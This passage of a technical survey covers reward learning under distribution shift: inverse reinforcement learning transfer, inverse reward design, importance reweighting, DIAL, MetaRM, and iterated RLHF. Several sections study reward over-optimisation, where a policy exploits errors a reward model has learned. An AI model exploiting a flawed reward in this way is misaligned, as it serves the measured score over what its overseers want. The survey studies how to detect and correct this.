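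Knowing which features matter can also remove the ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states and 20 actions, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment). This left three weights to find instead of 8,000 reward values, and two experts were enough to determine them exactly. The method requires the engineer to choose the right features first.

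These results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy perfectly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the rank condition can be badly misleading, as *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows with a two-state example. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and only a tiny effect in the second. The rank condition holds however tiny that effect is, but the experts barely reveal a preference, so a reward with its sign reversed fits them almost perfectly. That reward performs very poorly in a third environment where actions do matter.

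Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ, which measures how different the two environments' undetectable reward changes are. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Shrinking θ from 60 to 6 degrees makes this bound about 90 times weaker. The constants can be so unfavourable that the bound is of little use for deciding how many demonstrations to collect, but the effect of the angle also appeared in practice. They inferred rewards from experts facing north and east winds. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the rewards then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had changed places. A single expert can be enough if the new environment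 is close to the old one.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Expert demonstrations are hard to collect, whereas changing the friction in a simulator or moving a few obstacles is often easy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm choose the environment for each demonstration. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

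After this warm-up, the loss across the available environments provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. The loss in an environment outside the set may include an additional error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

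In a test with 100 random mazes, active selection without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes whose goals were all blocked off. These mazes are informative because an expert who wanders aimlessly in one shows that no reachable square is better than another.

Villin and colleagues also learned from sets of ten small random environments and tested the results on 1,000 unseen ones. The table gives the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. In the "even" sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, and in the "uneven" sets some pairs differed much more than others.

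| Source of the demonstrations | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, inferred reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copied policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Variety mattered far more than clever selection in the even sets. In the last two rows, a reward inferred in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, which counts against the usual argument for rewards. The version without a warm-up did best in both columns, although the theorem doesn't cover it. All these environments were small enough to list every state, and the method assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator's randomness is known.

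Estimation noise is another source of error. The usual procedure estimates a reward in the source environment, then treats it as fixed when finding a policy for the target. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve the two steps together, which cancels the leading effect of one type of source error on the target values. Their results in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with this analysis. But the approach doesn't resolve the ambiguity of the reward. It selects one of the possible rewards by fixing in advance the average reward in each state under a reference policy, and if that choice is wrong, more accurate estimation won't correct it.

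### Treating the given reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward that a designer has already written. Designers usually have certain situations in mind and check that the reward works there, so the robot should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations and stay uncertain about anything that didn't appear in them.

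Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights w*, and the designer supplies proxy weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. Inverse reward design assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃]).

A designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in training, and β represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the chosen proxy. Two rewards that would produce the same training behaviour remain about equally plausible, whichever one the designer wrote down. The robot samples several plausible rewards and chooses the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across them.

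In the previous section, the packing robot's five pairs of weights for function and shape ranged from (2, 0) to (0, 2). A paintbrush scores 2 under all of them. The clay and the toothbrush each score between 0 and 2, depending on the weights, so each has a worst case of 0. A robot that plans for the worst case will pack the paintbrush but has no reason to pack the clay or the toothbrush. It avoids confidently choosing the toothbrush, but it also leaves behind the clay that the teacher wanted.

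Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with targets to reach, and the designer's reward favoured short routes that stayed off the grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot usually went round it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings on every training square, but one of them registered lava as a target. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors registered.

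A harder version had no ready-made feature for lava. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each square, and the designer's reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The regression had no lava examples, so its scores for lava were arbitrary. The cautious robot, which used inverse reward design, still avoided most of the lava, almost as well as in the simple version. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The cautious robot did worse because the training behaviour now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. It had to find a weighted sum that matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about that sum.

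The method assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind, and that some weighted sum of its features comes close to the true reward. The tests used simulated designers, so they don't show how well the model of designers' mistakes fits real people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions.

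### New dynamics and new appearances

The identification theorems assume that the old and new environments have the same states, and that only the transitions between states or the discount factor change. The rewards of all the states in the old workshop don't determine the reward of a state in which the robot is holding clay, if no demonstration could have reached that state. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a learned reward has to be extended to any new states. A neural network does this automatically by returning some number for the clay state, but the theorems don't imply that the number is right.

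Restricting the reward to states doesn't help here. It prevents the reward from depending on steering left, but whether an object is long and thin is part of the state, and so is whether it is an art supply. AIRL could learn a reward for putting thin objects in the bag, and that reward would still apply with a new arm, new wheels and a rearranged room. The robot would then pack the toothbrush, using whatever movements the new dynamics required.

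Watching experts in many different rooms does not help either if every room contains only paintbrushes and mugs, because function and shape still vary together. In Villin and colleagues' analysis, this ambiguity would be part of the error that no number of demonstrations can remove. The ambiguity would shrink if the objects on the table changed, but not if only the floor's friction did.

Inverse reward design responds to new appearances only if the robot's features distinguish them from familiar ones. If its vision system labels a toothbrush only as a "long, thin object", the toothbrush has the same features as a paintbrush. Every plausible reward then gives it the same high score, and even the cautious robot packs it.

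## Can a reward model be refitted to a new distribution without new preference labels?

Preference labels are slow to collect, and a policy in training can change its outputs faster than people can judge them. Unlabelled outputs are easy to get, because the policy can generate as many as needed. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to refit a reward model using the old comparisons and whatever they can measure about the new outputs. The most direct way is to give more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the new outputs.

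### Why the original fit goes out of date

Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to about 80 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. In 98% of the starting policy's pairs, a 40-word summary was compared with a 60-word one, and people preferred the longer one. In the other 2%, a 100-word summary was compared with a 120-word one, and people preferred the shorter one. Every pair differs by 20 words, so the model has to give all of them the same probability that the longer summary wins. The best fit is 0.98, which means adding about 3.9 points for every 20 extra words.

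Training on this reward makes the policy wordier, until 98% of its pairs consist of a 100-word response and a 120-word one. The best model for these pairs would subtract 3.9 points for every 20 extra words. The old model still adds 3.9 points, so it ranks 98% of the new pairs wrongly.

Ackermann and colleagues put this in general form. Let L₀(θ) be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs from the starting policy π₀, and let L₁(θ) be its average loss on pairs from the current policy π. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds θ₀, which minimises L₀. The next policy update needs θ₁, which minimises L₁. By definition,

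L₁(θ₀) ≥ L₁(θ₁),

and the two sides are generally equal only at the first update. Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it fails to approach the right value as the data grow. Here the fitted reward is inconsistent, and so in general is the direction in which it pushes the policy. A reward model that could fit a curve to length would escape the problem, because it would get both kinds of pair right and θ₀ would serve as well as θ₁.

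### Reweighting the old comparisons

An average over one distribution equals a weighted average over another, provided that each example's weight is the ratio of its two probabilities. The loss on the new policy's pairs is therefore

L₁(θ) = E[w · loss(θ)], averaged over pairs from π₀.

The probability of a labelled pair is a product of four factors: the probability of the prompt, of each response, and of the judge's choice. The prompts and the judge haven't changed, so those factors cancel and leave

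w = π(winner | s) π(loser | s) / (π₀(winner | s) π₀(loser | s)).

Language models can compute these probabilities for existing text, so the weights require no new outputs or labels. Computing them does require access to the policy that generated the old responses, which a developer using somebody else's dataset may not have. The old policy must also be able to produce any response the new one can. This is formally true of language models, because they give every possible response a probability above zero.

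In the summary example, the long pairs get a weight of 0.98/0.02 = 49 and the short pairs get about 0.02. The reweighted fit then subtracts 3.9 points per 20 words, as it should. However, a few comparisons now have nearly all the weight. With 10,000 old comparisons, the effective sample size is about 208 by the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw².

The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues makes the same point. If no weight exceeds W and no single loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted model's loss on the new policy's pairs exceeds the best achievable by at most

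4W · 𝓡 + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

N is the number of comparisons, and 𝓡 (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily this family of reward models can fit random noise. Both terms shrink towards zero as N grows, so this fit is consistent, unlike the ordinary one. But both terms are multiplied by W, the largest weight. If W is 49, the second term is 49 times bigger, and offsetting that takes 2,401 times as many comparisons.

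Practitioners therefore usually make the weights less extreme, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the original bias. Sometimes dropping the weights altogether works better. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared full, clipped and absent weights in a related problem, updating a policy with responses that it generated after receiving feedback. Training without weights was more stable and gave better final results. This result is for policies, not reward models, but the weights are the same kind of ratio.

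### Retraining in rounds

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it in rounds. They train an ordinary reward model, then use it to train the policy for 100,000 sampled responses with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). Next they compute weights for the original preference pairs under the current policy and train a second reward model on the weighted pairs. Before continuing, they reset the network that PPO uses to predict future reward and make the current policy the new reference point for the KL penalty. They move the reference point because the new reward model should be most reliable near the current policy, not near the starting one.

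In the main experiments, the starting policy generated 278,496 pairs of responses and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The evaluation used the same gold model to measure how often each trained policy beat the reference answers in the dataset.

| Task and policy | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
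| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages over several random seeds (three, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points), and the 6.9B runs used a method related to PPO. The gains are large for summarisation and small for the chatbot. With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. A longer, single-seed run reached 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five, so the benefit seems to level off. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for plain PPO.

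### Did the weights cause the improvement?

These win rates measure policies, and the procedure changes more than the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 1B summariser with one seed. PPO scored 59.6%, and resetting the prediction network and the optimiser gave 60.0%. Keeping the original reward model but moving the reference point of the KL penalty gave 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three.

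Moving the reference point, without correcting the reward model, therefore produced 7.9 of the two-round method's 9.0-point gain. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. A weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the benefit, because tuning the penalty's strength improved PPO but didn't match the full method.

The size of the weights is another reason for doubt. In the language experiments, the researchers first replaced the ratio of the two probabilities, P₁/P₀, with a relative version that can't exceed 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001:

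w = (P₁ / (0.9 P₀ + 0.1 P₁))^0.001.

The logarithm of P₁/P₀ for a pair of responses could plausibly be 200. The ratio multiplies contributions from every token in both responses, so 200 tokens that each became e times as likely would be enough.

| Log-ratio | Raw weight | Power 0.001 only | Relative version, then power 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 1.22 | 1.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −200 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.82 | 0.82 |

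A pair that has become e²⁰⁰ times as likely gets only 0.2% more weight than a pair whose probability hasn't changed. The formula can still reduce the weight of pairs that have become less likely under the policy, but by no more than 18% over this range. In the earlier example, a power of 0.001 would raise the long pairs' share of the total weight from 2.00% to 2.02%, and the reward model would still score longer summaries higher.

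The appendix describes an exponent of 0.001 as roughly a geometric mean over the 106 tokens of a chatbot response. A true geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.009, so the weights are flatter than that description suggests. The appendix also reports that the relative version made no noticeable difference, with 74.4% when it was included and 74.3% without it. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO in the same comparison. A log-ratio of 200 becomes a weight of 1.22 with an exponent of 0.001 and about 400 with an exponent of 0.03. If the weights caused the gain, one would expect some trend across such a wide range.

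The experiments lack an obvious control, a second reward model trained on the same pairs with equal weights. Eisenstein and colleagues found that scores from separately trained reward models differ more on the outputs of a policy optimised against one of them. A new reward model might therefore help simply because it doesn't share all the errors the policy has learned to exploit. The theory also implies that more frequent refitting should work better, but less frequent refitting worked better in practice. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the prediction network is inaccurate after each reset.

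The cleanest support for the theory comes from a much smaller experiment, in which a policy chose points on a plane and the reward model had only four hidden units. The researchers used full-strength weights. As the policy moved, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's choices. Reweighting made it more accurate again, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled. So full-strength weights can work when the reward model is very simple and relevant examples are plentiful. The language results show that the whole procedure produces better policies, but they provide little evidence about whether weighting is the reason.

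### Weighting preference optimisation directly

Some developers train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats β log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) as the reward and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on it. The policy still moves away from the outputs in its training data, so the same correction seems natural. Weighted preference optimization multiplies each pair's loss by the probabilities of its two responses under the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the correct weight divides these probabilities by those under the old policy, and that the numerator alone suffices only if the old policy was equally likely to produce every response. In their tests, this weighting helped DPO in three of six comparisons and hurt it in the other three.

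*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a ratio and clips it at a maximum value to limit variance.

The target can also be a deployment setting instead of the current policy. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, allow the prompts, responses and preferences to change together. A policy doesn't give the probability of a user's prompt, so they estimate the ratio by comparing the training pairs with a small validation set from the target. To make this easier, they first reduce each pair to its loss or to the rewards that DPO implies for its two responses. A pair gets a high weight if values like its own are more common in the validation set than in the training set.

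The validation pairs carry preference labels, so this method needs some new feedback, though far less than a full dataset. Those labels let it adapt to changed preferences, which a ratio of response probabilities can't detect. According to Lodkaew and colleagues' poster, the win rate rose by about 4% overall compared with DPO. The gain was smaller for a shift from American to Indian cultural judgements than for shifts involving harmful responses or science questions, and performance fell as the shifts became more severe.

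*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a policy for the worst case within a set of possible preference distributions, without specifying a target distribution. This is useful if nobody knows how users will change. All of these methods adjust the policy directly, so their results are not evidence that a reward model has become more accurate.

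### What no set of weights can do

Take two reward models, R and R′, that assign the same difference in score to the winner and loser of every labelled pair. For any weights wᵢ, the loss of R is

Σ wᵢ · [−log σ(R(winnerᵢ) − R(loserᵢ))].

Replacing R with R′ changes none of the terms in the loss, so the two reward models have equal loss however the comparisons are weighted, and reweighting can't favour either one. For example, the packing robot's weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) for function and shape stay tied even if some paintbrush comparisons are counted ten times. Comparing clay with toothbrush would break the tie, but that comparison isn't in the data, so there is no term for it in the loss to reweight.

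This is consistent with the guarantee that a reweighted fit approaches the best one, because that guarantee applies only when the old policy could have produced the new examples. A robot whose table never held clay doesn't meet that condition. A language model technically does, but a decisive pair with a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ under the old policy won't appear in any real dataset, and the weight it would need makes the error bound useless. Methods that train for the worst case have the same limit if they consider only reweightings of existing pairs.

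Reweighting is useful in a narrower situation, when relevant comparisons exist but are rare and the reward model is too simple to fit them along with everything else. If the robot's data included a reasonable number of comparisons between clay and toothbrushes, the two-weight model could fit them without reweighting.

### Matching the new domain to the old one

Unlabelled examples from the target domain carry information that reweighting doesn't use. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses these examples to change how the reward model represents its inputs. Its method, DIAL, uses a 2-billion-parameter language model to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers. A reward head, trained on the labelled source pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computes a score from the embedding.

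A second head, the critic, also gives each embedding a number and tries to maximise

average on source examples − average on target examples,

with a penalty that keeps its output from changing too steeply. The largest gap it can achieve approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the points of one distribution have to travel to turn it into the other. The language model then adjusts its embeddings to reduce this gap. If it succeeds, the critic can't tell source from target, and a boundary between good and bad responses in the source may also apply in the target. Unlike KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance still gives a useful direction when the two sets of embeddings don't overlap at all.

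DIAL usually improved accuracy on the target domain. A reward model trained on English answers to legal questions was 60% accurate on Korean translations. DIAL raised this to 68%, and a model trained on labelled Korean pairs reached 69%. Across three languages and three topics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. With ten labelled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. Transfer from short argument fragments to full student essays was harder. The rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.508 to 0.556, but a simpler baseline reached 0.562 and a model trained on marked essays reached 0.855.

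Wu and Choudhury also applied DIAL during reinforcement learning. The training prompts were 227 borderline requests, each of which the policy should either answer or refuse. After each pass through them, DIAL adapted the reward model using the policy's latest responses as the target domain. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained with a fixed reward model.

A test with a planted spurious feature, in which the model had to pick the odd one out of five foods, bears more directly on confounding. In one source domain, every list held four fruits and one other item, so "doesn't belong with the others" and "isn't a fruit" gave the same answer. The unlabeled target lists held four items from another category, such as snacks. A model that followed only the rule "isn't a fruit" would average about 15% accuracy on those lists, because it would never pick the odd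 item when that item was a fruit (a quarter of the lists) and would have to guess among all five items in the rest.

| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Fruits → snacks | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| Vegetables → desserts | 17.4% | 38.9% |
| Snacks → sauces | 24.8% | 68.3% |
| Vegetables → fruits | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| Average of all 20 pairings | 31.8% | 55.9% |

DIAL did better in all 20 pairings without using any target labels. The source-only average of 31.8% suggests that ordinary training had often already taught the model part of the right rule. But the improvement is far larger than reweighting could explain, because the reweighted data would still have contained only lists of fruit.

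### What matching assumes, and when it does harm

The packing robot example shows where the extra information comes from. For simplicity, let the embedding be the score and the function and shape weights add up to 2. The labelled paintbrushes then score 2 and the labelled mugs score 0. Suppose the new table holds equal numbers of clay blocks and toothbrushes, whose scores are the two weights.

| Weights (function, shape) | Source scores | Target scores (clay, toothbrush) | Wasserstein distance |
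|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 |

The labelled pairs can't distinguish between these rows, but matching eliminates the middle three, on the assumption that the new objects divide into good and bad as sharply as the old ones did. Matching can't distinguish the top row from the bottom one. Gradient descent goes to whichever is nearer, so a model that starts at (1.5, 0.5) ends with the correct reward, while one that starts at (0.5, 1.5) goes from a partial feature bias to a complete one, scoring shape alone.

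Unequal proportions can determine the choice. If one labelled object in five is good and one new object in five is clay, only (2, 0) gives a match. The odd-one-out lists similarly have one right answer and four wrong ones in both domains, which may partly explain why DIAL did well. But if one new object in five is a toothbrush and the rest are clay, only (0, 2) gives a match, and the robot will leave behind everything the teacher wanted. DIAL therefore needs good target examples to resemble good source examples in the network's embedding and to make up a similar share of the data.

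Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target domain is at most the error in the source plus (K/2) times the Wasserstein distance, where K limits how steeply the reward can change. This distance is between the prompts and responses themselves, which training can't alter, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between embeddings. For the bound to carry over, the correct score for a given embedding must be the same in both domains, which unlabelled data can't confirm. In the bottom row of the table, the embeddings match perfectly and the fit to the source is as good as in any other row, yet the toothbrush scores higher than the clay.

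They acknowledge this kind of shortcut. If the source task is to pick a vegetable out of a list of fruits and the target task is to pick a fruit out of a list of vegetables, the network could align the embeddings of fruits and vegetables and still reward "isn't a fruit". They suggest using more varied target data, which makes it harder to match the domains this way.

Matching also does harm when people care about the difference between the domains. If readers prefer formal prose to slang, a network that learns to represent the two identically can no longer score slang lower. And if people's preferences have changed, a good match will carry the old preferences into the new domain.

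### Spreading out the scores of new outputs

A reward model that has drifted out of its depth often gives nearly the same score to every response. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, try to restore its ability to tell new outputs apart. Their method, MetaRM, takes k unlabelled responses to the same prompt (five in their experiments) and measures how far apart their scores r are:

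J = (2/k²) Σ σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|), summed over all pairs of responses.

At each step, MetaRM makes a trial change to the reward model's parameters that increases J. It computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on old labelled pairs at the trial parameters, then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This roughly favours updates from the old pairs that also help distinguish the new responses.

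The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and alternated between adapting the reward model and training the policy. The table gives the percentage of 100 test prompts on which GPT-4 judged the trained policy better or worse than the model before reinforcement learning; the rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness (better/worse) | Helpfulness (better/worse) | Summaries (better/worse) |
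|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 / 12 | 39 / 9 | 51 / 38 |
| 2 | 65 / 4 | 62 / 5 | 55 / 30 |
| 3 | 69 / 3 | 73 / 4 | 67 / 19 |
| 4 | 64 / 5 | 67 / 6 | 78 / 17 |
| 5 | – | – | 72 / 20 |

Human judges saw the same rise and late decline. Against a policy trained with ordinary PPO, the best MetaRM round won 54% and lost 15% on harmlessness, won 65% and lost 5% on helpfulness, and won 62% and lost 31% on summaries. Some of this advantage may come from extra training and from choosing the best of several rounds. On prompts from different datasets, MetaRM won 39% and lost 18% against PPO on helpfulness, and won 40% and lost 26% on harmlessness.

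These results are again about policies. For the reward model itself, Dou and colleagues show that its scores on new outputs became more spread out and that its accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset stayed about the same. Neither finding shows that the model ranked the new outputs correctly. J rises by the same amount whether the reward model confidently scores the better response higher or the worse one.

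MetaRM has no effect on the confounding in the packing robot's two-weight model. The trial change that best separates clay from toothbrush raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. Their sum doesn't change, so neither does the loss on paintbrushes and mugs, and the resulting gradient changes both weights equally, as ordinary training would. DIAL behaves differently because the loss it minimises includes the distance to the target examples. In a neural network, MetaRM's trial change can affect which old pairs matter most, but the old labels are still the only source of information about which response is better.

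*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model another kind of unlabelled input, the policy's internal activations, which change as the policy does. It reports significant performance gains for little extra computation. Such inputs let the scores depend on how far the policy has drifted, but they don't show whether people would approve of its new behaviour.

### Letting the system label its own outputs

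If people won't label the new outputs, a program can generate the labels. Reward learning on policy does this by sampling several answers to a prompt, grouping those that mean the same thing, and labeling an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented it with ten answers per prompt and a minimum group size of four. It did worse than PPO in three of the four settings they tested. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1% against PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied much more between seeds. The method relies on the policy's most common answer being its best. If a robot usually reached for the toothbrush by mistake, the method would label that choice as better, and retraining would reinforce the mistake.

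Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, anchor the labels to something outside the model. Their policies operate a computer, play a text-based household game or write code, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. The reward model is a language model that reasons about each step and then votes +1 or −1 on it, usually three times. The training signal for a step combines the final outcome O, which is +1 or −1, with the average vote:

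R = O + λ · (average vote).

The policy trains on R, and each of the reward model's votes receives a reward of R times the vote. Suppose λ = 1, the attempt succeeds, and the votes on one step are +1, +1 and −1. Then R = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so each positive vote receives 4/3 and the negative vote receives −4/3. If the same attempt had failed, R would be −2/3, so each positive vote would receive −2/3 and the negative vote 2/3. With λ = 1, votes can cancel the outcome if they all go against it, but they can never outweigh it.

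This made the reward models somewhat more accurate. Their agreement with a stronger model's judgements of individual steps rose from 86.0% to 88.7% on computer tasks and from 47.0% to 52.4% in the household game. Accuracy at predicting the final outcome rose from 55.2% to 57.6% on computer tasks and from 59.6% to 61.1% in the household game. Automatically rewriting tasks that were too easy or too hard raised agreement on individual steps further, to 91.3% and 56.4%. Wang and colleagues argue that when nearly every attempt fails or succeeds, the reward model learns to recognise only one kind of step.

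Updating the reward model without rewriting tasks raised the policy's success rate by 1.3 points on familiar computer tasks and 4.5 points in the household game. In the reward model's training, λ is the weight given to the model's own votes. Raising it from ¼ to 4 in the game increased the reward model's accuracy on individual steps from 51.8% to 57.4% but reduced its accuracy on outcomes from 62.5% to 60.2%. At λ = 4, two votes out of three are enough to override the result of the check.

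## Which new feedback corrects a wrong reward with the least effort?

The packing robot couldn't learn whether its teacher cares about function or shape from ten thousand more comparisons of paintbrushes with mugs, or from reweighting the old ones. A single comparison of clay with a toothbrush would help a great deal. If the teacher chooses the clay, the odds of the weights (2, 0) over (0, 2) rise by a factor of about 7.4 under the Bradley-Terry model, and three such choices raise them by a factor of about 400. The effort of correcting a reward therefore depends less on the number of new labels than on whether they distinguish between the possible rewards.

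### Relabelling what the policy does now

Developers often correct a reward model by repeating the procedure that produced it. The current policy generates pairs of outputs, people label them, and developers retrain the reward model on the labels, then train the policy against the new reward model. Researchers call this loop iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

In the previous section's length example, people liked summaries of about 80 words, but the reward model could only add or subtract a fixed amount per word, and it drove the policy to write 100 words or more. People who compare two of these long summaries will usually prefer the shorter one. Retraining on the new labels alone makes the model penalise every extra word, and the policy shortens its summaries well past 80 words until another round of labels makes the model reward extra words again. Pooling equal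 numbers of old and new labels stops this cycle, but the labels then favour the longer summary in exactly half the pairs, so the model ignores length. A reward model that can fit a curve does better, because the pooled labels give it plenty of examples on both sides of the 80-word peak.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in a second set of runs. The researchers trained them on the newest labels, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all the labels pooled.

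All three approaches beat a single round. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200, while the fourth-round policies' gold scores stayed above zero. Pooling worked best and also brought the proxy scores closer to the gold scores in each round, which is direct evidence that the reward model itself improved.

The runs that used only the newest labels are the clearest test of relabelling. Their reward models trained on 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so the improvement probably came from using the current policy's outputs rather than from more data. The further gain from pooling is harder to interpret, because pooling also quadruples the data by the fourth round. A run with 4,000 labels on the starting policy's outputs would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of newer outputs.

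Progress slowed after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Correcting a reward model also doesn't necessarily undo the behaviour a policy learned from the faulty one. When the researchers continued training from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option.

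Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the loop can even reinforce errors, because the policy generates the examples on which the reward model retrains. They propose adding a correction to each response's reward. In the simplest version, where r is the response's score and U its true value, the correction is

−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²,

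where γ sets the strength and ‖∇r‖ measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. Overrated responses therefore lose points and underrated ones gain them. Since nobody knows U in practice, a second version uses the change in the response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score, the response was probably overrated, and the correction lowers its reward further.

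They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with another language model in place of human judges. On 817 questions, the version with access to this judge beat the ordinary loop 440 times and lost 256 times. The practical version won 242, lost 201 and tied 374, so its advantage was small. In a simpler experiment with a known true reward, the ordinary loop was most likely to fail when the reward model was too small to represent that reward, as in the length example.

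More rounds of feedback may also be an inefficient way to remove a feature bias, since a label records which response is better but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that when a bias is correlated with quality, existing remedies, including iterated RLHF, cannot fully remove it without making the responses worse.

For the packing robot, relabelling is an inefficient way to get feedback about clay. If the robot packs the toothbrush 98% of the time and the clay 2% of the time, two attempts at the same table differ only about 4% of the time. A person who labels 1,000 pairs therefore makes about 39 useful comparisons, or none if the robot always packs the toothbrush.

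### Teaching the missing feature

Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop usually knows what the robot is doing wrong. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) uses this knowledge in a method called FERL. The robot starts with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as height above the table. When a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates how well those features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

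The person does this with feature traces. To teach "close to the laptop", they put the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and move it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions. A neural network then learns to assign each state a feature value. The Bradley-Terry formula, with this value in place of the reward, gives the probability that one state has more of the feature than another.

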